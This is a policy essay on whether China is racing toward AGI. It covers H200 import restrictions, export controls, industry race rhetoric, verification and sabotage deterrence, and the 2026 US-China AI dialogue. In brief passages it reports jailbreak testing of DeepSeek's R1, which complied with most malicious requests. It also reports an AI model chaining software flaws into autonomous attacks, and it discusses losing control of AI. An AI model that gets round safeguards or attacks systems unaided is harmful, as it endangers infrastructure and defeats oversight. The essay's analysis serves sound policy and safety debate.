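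Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian trade report that relays Reuters. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, those orders were worth some $54 billion, about as much as Alibaba plans to invest in three years. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the real demand may have been lower. But the companies' modest spending was clearly not all by choice.

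Their government was less keen. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes emergency meetings at which Chinese officials discussed whether to allow the chips in. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with every H200. In March 2026, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* relayed a report that Beijing had agreed to imports. Two months later, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. A source said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

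Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first arrived in August under case-by-case import licences from Beijing, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

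Those numbers may not be reliable. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales yet, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It gave no specific reason, though Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) links the wider change in its market to national security.

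A government trying to reach AGI in the next few years would hardly leave so many useful chips in a warehouse. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. CNA attributes Beijing's caution to reluctance to depend more on American technology, which would mean Beijing put independence ahead of speed.

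Beijing made one exception that complicates this reading. CNA relays a July report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted companies to run the trained models on Chinese chips. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, about a quarter of what Washington's limits would have allowed ten companies to buy. Beijing would have had no reason to reserve its best chips for training if it didn't care how good its best models were.

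Beijing might also be racing more patiently. Chinese leaders who expected AGI in ten or fifteen years might want to build it on chips that Washington couldn't cut off. The table splits the 100 racing Chinas equally between those sprinting for AGI and those prepared to wait, again with invented probabilities.

| Type of China | Number at the start | Share that would restrict H200 imports | Number left | Chance afterwards |
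|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not racing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60% |
| Sprinting for AGI in the next few years | 50 | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Racing patiently on Chinese chips | 50 | 70% | 35 | 35% |

On these numbers, the restrictions lower the chance of a sprint from 25% to 5% but raise the chance of a patient race from 25% to 35%, so the overall chance that China is racing falls only from 50% to 40%. The H200 episode therefore helps in deciding whether America has a few months to spare for safety, but is much less useful for planning for 2040.

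The American terms may also have put Beijing off. The rule that took effect in January 2026 required the chips to be tested in the United States and subjected them to a 25% tariff. Chinese officials might distrust chips that had been through an American laboratory. They could also expect Washington to change its mind again, which would make relying heavily on the H200 risky for any Chinese government. Khaleej Times' source said a change on the American side was part of why Chinese buyers pulled back, but didn't make clear what had changed.

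Giving up chips was the earlier example of a costly signal, but Beijing's refusal of them gives Washington little reassurance because Beijing had another reason to refuse. It wanted Chinese chipmakers to have more customers.

### Whether American moves changed Chinese aims

Some critics think that American policy is creating the rival the United States fears. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. To show this, critics would have to establish that American actions made China want something it did not want before, not just that China acted after the United States did.

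The strongest candidate is the export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, which restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Later rules covered more chips and many more Chinese companies, and in April 2025 the Trump administration temporarily stopped sales of the H20 chip. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which many Western manufacturers need. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. Such retaliation is clearly a reaction to American policy, but a country can retaliate without changing its goals for AI.

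Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. As Anthropic points out, it had already launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the same growth would have brought the third to about 300 billion. By this crude estimate, the controls might account for the remaining 44 billion.

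Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, though, and any trend may reflect American policy. Washington had acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so part of the second increase could have been a reaction too. Graylin believes that the controls have clearly sped up work on Chinese alternatives, which he puts one or two generations behind the best Western products. The speed-up is plausible, since companies that could no longer buy from Nvidia had to look elsewhere. But they would have needed other chips whether or not they wanted to build AGI.

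ChatGPT is a more obvious reason than the export controls for Chinese officials to have started discussing general AI. The Politburo's sentence about it came six months after the controls and five months after ChatGPT's release. Similarly, Xi's April 2025 speech about chips and basic software came in the same month as the H20 ban, but also three months after DeepSeek's R1 had shown what Chinese companies could do.

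*Opposing Data Centers* says that China's share of the world's computing power fell from 33% before October 2022 to about 14%, and attributes the drop to US chip export controls. But American companies greatly increased their own spending during those years, so China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls.

The H200 episode is a partial test of whether the controls created China's drive for self-reliance. If they did, relaxing them might have weakened that drive, but Beijing restricted imports instead. Beijing may have wanted independence all along, or it may have learned from the controls not to rely on American chips, and one friendlier decision would not change that. The two explanations differ on how much harm the controls did, but both suggest that Washington can't quickly reverse China's drive for self-reliance.

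An American technical advance may have influenced Chinese AI development more directly than any American policy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not disclose its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson conclude that faster American progress brings faster Chinese progress. But DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and even if it copied the method, that would not show that Beijing had a new goal.

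The congressional commission's November 2024 call for a Manhattan Project seems to have had even less effect on Chinese aims. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete searched the 793-page report and found that it mentions AGI only where the commission recommends that the United States race to build it. The report also defined AGI inconsistently, as both systems "as good as" humans and systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at everything.

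Beijing did not respond to the commission's recommendation with a Manhattan Project of its own. Its next annual work report promised to expand AI+, and its 2026 Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as Transformer notes. Gao Wen's article on the importance of being first to make the breakthrough appeared three months after the recommendation, but also a month after R1, so either could have prompted it. Because the commission can only advise Congress, Beijing's muted response is weak evidence about how it would react to a real American project.

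American rhetoric can still influence arguments inside China. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were pressing for safety rules. One remark does not show that policy changed, but it suggests how policy could begin to change without Beijing becoming more ambitious, if its more cautious advisers lose arguments.

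### A race among American companies

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the AGI race is real but is between American companies, which cite the danger of Chinese AGI to justify going faster and to resist regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar case in the paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In 2026 he, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China, and Transformer's article draws on their work.

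American tech executives were citing competition with China to seek money and oppose regulation before ChatGPT existed. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

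Politicians make the same argument. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz wanted the United States to put beating China ahead of regulation. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how the industry's allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars.

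Companies also cite China to support opposite policies. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, including China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants other countries to build on American technology. American officials have also changed what they mean by winning. Some Biden officials feared that China would reach AGI first, while several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near and define victory as having the world run on American technology. Those advisers still call it a race, which suggests that their belief in a race does not rest on evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

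If this account is right, the race does not depend on China's aims, because it is driven by competition among American companies rather than by a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, if China stopped all work on advanced AI and let inspectors confirm it, the United States would feel safer and could slow down. But if competition among companies drives the race, Google would still worry about OpenAI, and OpenAI about Anthropic, because each could lose customers and investors to the others. They would slow down only if they agreed to do it together or the government made them.

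American beliefs about China would still matter in that situation. If members of Congress believed that China was sprinting towards AGI, they would hesitate to regulate American companies. If they learned that it was not, the industry would lose one of its best arguments against regulation. Better research on China could therefore help to slow the race, even though China did not start it.

A claim that companies find useful in lobbying can still be true. Company influence also explains opposition to safety rules better than it explains the chip controls. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13% of its revenue. A government that simply did what technology companies wanted would not have taken that business away. Transformer itself traces the controls partly to officials and researchers with long-standing worries about advanced AI, some of them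 at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

### The reply from those who fear China

Anthropic's paper makes the best-developed case that the threat is real. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party would put powerful AI to dangerous use, whether or not the party had hurried to get it. The paper does not claim that China is close to winning a race to AGI, and it objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line.

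Security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the region's ethnic minorities. Such repression has so far needed many people to carry it out, and Anthropic fears that better AI would remove that limit. Anthropic also says that China's armed forces use DeepSeek's models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic's own model, Mythos Preview, can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

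Anthropic also responds to the figures on spending and clusters, saying that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and that a shortage of chips holds them back. If so, China's present restraint doesn't show what it would do with more chips. The H200 episode is evidence against part of this argument, since Beijing turned away many of the chips its companies wanted. But those companies ordered far more chips than they received, which supports the claim that they are short of them.

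A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing meant harm. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

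Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and stricter chip controls would hold back its competitors. It also says Beijing has put "tens of billions of dollars" into AI and chips, but that is a small sum beside what four American companies plan to spend this year. Its examples of repression and military use, however, do not depend on its commercial interests, and they would remain a concern even if China were not racing to AGI.

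Anthropic's case nevertheless depends on China's intentions, because it rests on what the party would do with powerful AI. The claim that China will not slow down rests instead on how badly the party wants to build it. Surveillance in Xinjiang is good evidence of how the party would use powerful AI, but almost no evidence of how badly it wants to build it. A government could be eager to use AI against its opponents and still be content to let American companies pay for the next breakthrough.

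## Which policies depend on what China intends

The United States has to choose its AI policies before anyone can be sure how badly China wants AGI. Officials can still consider how each policy would turn out if China is already racing, if it would race only in response to an American race, or if it would not race either way. A policy that does well in all three cases can go ahead while specialists disagree about which is true, but officials have to judge what China wants before adopting one that helps in one case and backfires in another.

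The table does this for eight policies. Its entries are rough judgements of how each policy affects American security, including the danger of losing control of AI.

| Policy | China is already racing | China would race only if the US did | China would not race in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash programme to build AGI | Helps only if the US can win safely | Harmful: it starts the race | Harmful: it adds haste with no rival to beat |
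| Chip export controls | Helpful: they slow the Chinese effort | Mixed: China is less able to race but more suspicious | Slightly harmful: they cost trade and influence |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful, mainly against criminals and other states |
| Threatening to sabotage a rival's project | May buy time, at some risk of war | Harmful: it gives China a reason to race in secret | Harmful: there is no project to stop |
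| Slowing down alone | Harmful if the slowdown outlasts the American lead | Helpful | Helpful |
| Shared safety research | Helpful if it does not make Chinese models more powerful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Verified limits on both countries | Helpful if inspectors can catch cheating in time | Very helpful | Slightly helpful, in case China's aims change |

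### Policies that make sense against all three

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways of attacking them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). If China is racing, better security would protect an American lead. It would also make slowing down safer, because a lead is worth little if a thief can copy the weights overnight. If China has no interest in AGI, it might not try to steal the weights, but criminals still might. The main drawback is that Chinese leaders might see armed guards and security clearances at a company's laboratory as signs of a military project.

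A channel for reporting incidents is useful even between enemies. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点* (2026) describes as an encrypted telegraph link. It was working by August, although neither country had given up on winning the Cold War. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

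Shared safety research is worth pursuing whatever China intends if it makes accidents less likely without making the other side's AI more powerful. Permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, are a precedent. Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks in the 1960s but refused to help China with them in the 1990s. AI safety is harder to separate from performance, because a method that makes a model follow orders more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Ways of testing for dangerous behaviour are probably safer to share, though a test can reveal which dangers its designers have found.

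Verified limits belong in this group only if verification works. They would be most valuable if China were already racing, but China would then also have the strongest motive to refuse them or cheat.

### Policies that can backfire

The case for a government crash programme depends heavily on China's aims. If China would race only in response, the programme would create a new rival. If China would never race, American developers would be skipping safety work to stay ahead of a rival that isn't racing. Even if China is already racing, the programme makes sense only if the United States can win without losing control of what it builds. People who agree about China's aims may still disagree about whether it can.

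A unilateral slowdown has nearly the opposite pattern, but its length matters. If American companies are four months ahead and can keep their models from being stolen, they can spend three months on extra testing and still finish first, whatever China wants. A two-year halt would give the lead to a China that was racing. The longer the proposed slowdown, the more confident officials need to be about Chinese aims. Washington could also make the slowdown conditional and speed up again if it saw China gathering its chips in one place, but this would work only if it noticed in time.

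Chip controls are harder to classify. They slow China down if it is racing and limit how fast it could start if it is not. But they may also give it more reason to start, and the evidence on whether past controls changed China's aims is inconclusive. Controls also affect how much Washington knows about China's chip supply. An American company that sells chips to China knows roughly how many it has sold, whereas outsiders have to guess how many Chinese factories produce. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" but conceded that China would make its own if America did not sell chips.

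The threat of sabotage is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI system that could defeat it. The threatened country would start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If each country expects this, neither can hope to win by racing ahead, so both hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI because Beijing could easily detect the project and would have every reason to attack it.

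Their proposal would deter any country from making a bid for dominance, whatever its intentions, but the country threatening sabotage would still have to judge when a rival was making one. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when a bid for dominance may look just like the training of a new commercial chatbot. A government that guessed wrong would attack a commercial project and might start the war it feared. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two countries to reduce this danger by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of response, sharing more information and building large data centres away from cities.

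Sabotage may also only delay China's progress. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A delay of a few months would matter more in a very fast AI race, but China could use the time to move its chips somewhere safer. If China had not been racing before the sabotage, it would then have a good reason to start racing in secret.

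### Racing first and negotiating from a lead

Some advocates of racing see it as a route to an agreement. In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States and its allies build a clear lead and use part of it for safety work if the last stage proved dangerous. Once China saw that it would lose, they would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it gave up the race. He thought an arms control treaty between equals would be unstable, because either side could break it and quickly gain a decisive lead.

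The Trump administration also wants to keep a lead, but it is already negotiating. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for staying ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November, while presenting the results of talks with Beijing, he said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

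The writer Gwern has asked advocates of racing what the United States would do after it won. Suppose an American company builds AGI six months before a Chinese one does. Unless the United States uses those six months to stop China, both countries end up with AGI. It could try sabotage, an ultimatum or war, and each needs its own justification. For four years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

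Aschenbrenner answers that a lead in superintelligence would be worth far more, because AI systems could do decades of research in a year or so. He compares such a lead to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won easily. If he is right, winning the race would give the United States the power to disarm China. But Chinese leaders could foresee this, which would give them a reason to attack before the American project finished. They would also have little reason to believe an American promise of restraint, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. A larger American lead would therefore let Washington demand better terms, but give Beijing less reason to trust Washington to keep them.

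The plan also assumes that China would be racing anyway. If so, the United States gives up little by postponing a deal until it is further ahead. But if China would race only in response, it will join the race while the United States is building its lead, and a deal that would have been fairly easy to reach at the start will become hard. China might also refuse to accept that it had lost, as the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 atomic plan despite the American monopoly on nuclear weapons.

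### Checking instead of trusting

Verification could allow the two governments to limit AI without first determining each other's intentions, because inspectors can look for the things a large AI project needs.

Chips are the easiest place to start, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check later that it was where its owner said. They would need access to Chinese factories and those that supply American companies, and would have to account for chips already smuggled. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

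Inspectors would need evidence from the chips to tell these apart. Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to get it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory. The owner would keep enough information about its training runs to show how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would check that information against the saved records. They would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

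Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used 5% of a data centre's chips for a secret run, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 0.1%, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore better at detecting large forbidden projects than small ones. It also assumes that the records have not been falsified, and a government with the chips in its own buildings would have plenty of time to tamper with them.

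Some progress in AI would escape these checks. A better training method can fit in an email, and a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project could match one from two years earlier with an eighth of the computing power, so a fixed limit on it would gradually stop working. A country could also obey limits on training while using thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research.

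The faster a cheat could gain a decisive advantage, the better verification must be. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. Suppose a secret Chinese project would take eight months to reach superintelligence, and inspectors would need three to detect it. The United States would then have five months to act. That might be enough if American companies could restart their own work in a few weeks, but not if they had dismantled their data centres.

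#### Why an honest state might refuse

A state can refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding a secret project, even though a refusal would look like evidence of one. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they make the inspected country easier to attack. Often no arrangement does both. A list of every large Chinese data centre would help American inspectors, but it would also give targets to anyone planning sabotage. American threats to sabotage Chinese AI projects would therefore make verified limits harder to negotiate.

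A weak state may also want to hide its weakness. Inspections in 1959 would have shown that Khrushchev had almost none of the missiles he boasted about. Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, then obstructed United Nations inspectors for years. Saddam Hussein did not want Iran to know how weak he was. He also suspected that the inspectors were spying for the United States, which did use the inspections to gather intelligence. American officials took his behaviour as a sign that he still had banned weapons, but after the 2003 invasion they found no stockpiles.

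Companies would object too. DeepSeek would not want American visitors to see how it trains good models with few chips, and OpenAI would not want Chinese visitors in its data centres. Washington could learn more from a refusal if it had offered inspections that protected such secrets, for example by counting the chips at a site without looking at what was on them, because a government would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse those.

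So verification would reduce, but not eliminate, Washington's need to understand China's aims. China specialists would still help interpret a refusal and work out which form of inspection Beijing might accept.

### The US–China dialogue in 2026

The first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the two governments wanted different things from it. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States wanted to manage the technology's risks.

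That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US president.

President Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026, over three summits.

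| Summit in 2026 | Reported outcome | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Most of the details |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side would report |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, and a promise of "joint guardrails" | Which decisions count, how anyone would check, and what the guardrails are |

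The Chinese government's account of the September agreement, published by its state news agency as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the White House account on the main points. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using the channel. It was also unclear when the channel would open. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already running, but five weeks later Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

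For the channel to work, each government has to find out about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that they might report an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

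Bessent described broader aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them. His position is close to the table's case for shared safety research and an incident channel, neither of which requires the United States to trust China.

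Six days later, and three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use remotely. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington was therefore pursuing one policy that helps against all three possible Chinas and another whose value depends on which of them is real. Chinese officials who already suspected that safety talks were a way to hold China back could cite the timing as evidence.

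#### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent said this agreement had nothing to do with competition. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the same day, though KJZZ reports that he gave no details.

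The military understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. The reported terms concern how armies use AI, so either country could follow them while racing to AGI.

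Human involvement may also offer less protection than it seems to. CCTV News, citing CNN, reports that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The analyst passed on the answer, and US forces prepared to board the ship before an officer caught the mistake at the last moment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA that wartime commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

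#### What each side could learn

Xi's statement about human control is weak evidence of whether China is racing, because all three possible Chinas would want to control their AI. American promises are no easier to judge. Some Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and an unwritten promise about military AI gives Beijing even less to check.

Washington could learn more from whether China makes its companies report incidents. An order to Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors would have to reach many people, and specialists could study its wording and watch how officials enforced it. A report about a serious accident would also reveal something about what a Chinese laboratory was building, which a government hiding a crash programme would want to avoid. But a lack of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that China had no incidents,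 did not know about the ones it had, or did not want to admit them.

China's choice of delegates is also a clue to its intentions. If Beijing sent diplomats again, it might still see AI mainly as a way to improve relations with Washington. Sending engineers and regulators would suggest that it wanted to discuss the technology itself, though it might only want to learn what American engineers know.

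American officials hope for the same kind of benefit. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. She added that a country that shut itself out would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read such statements too, which gives them an ordinary security reason to say little in the talks, even if they have no aggressive plans to hide.

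Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether Washington regulates its most advanced models enough. If they mean it, they are worried about an American accident as well as American dominance, and better American safety rules might reassure them. They could judge Washington by whether it requires American companies to report incidents. But Trump has declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. If the United States failed to pass a reporting rule, the reason might be domestic opposition to regulation, but Beijing could easily take the failure as a sign that Washington had never been serious.

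Beijing also has to judge how long an American promise will last. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has only about two years left in office. A channel staffed by permanent technical officials, of the kind Triolo suggests, might be more likely than the Geneva talks to survive the next change of president.
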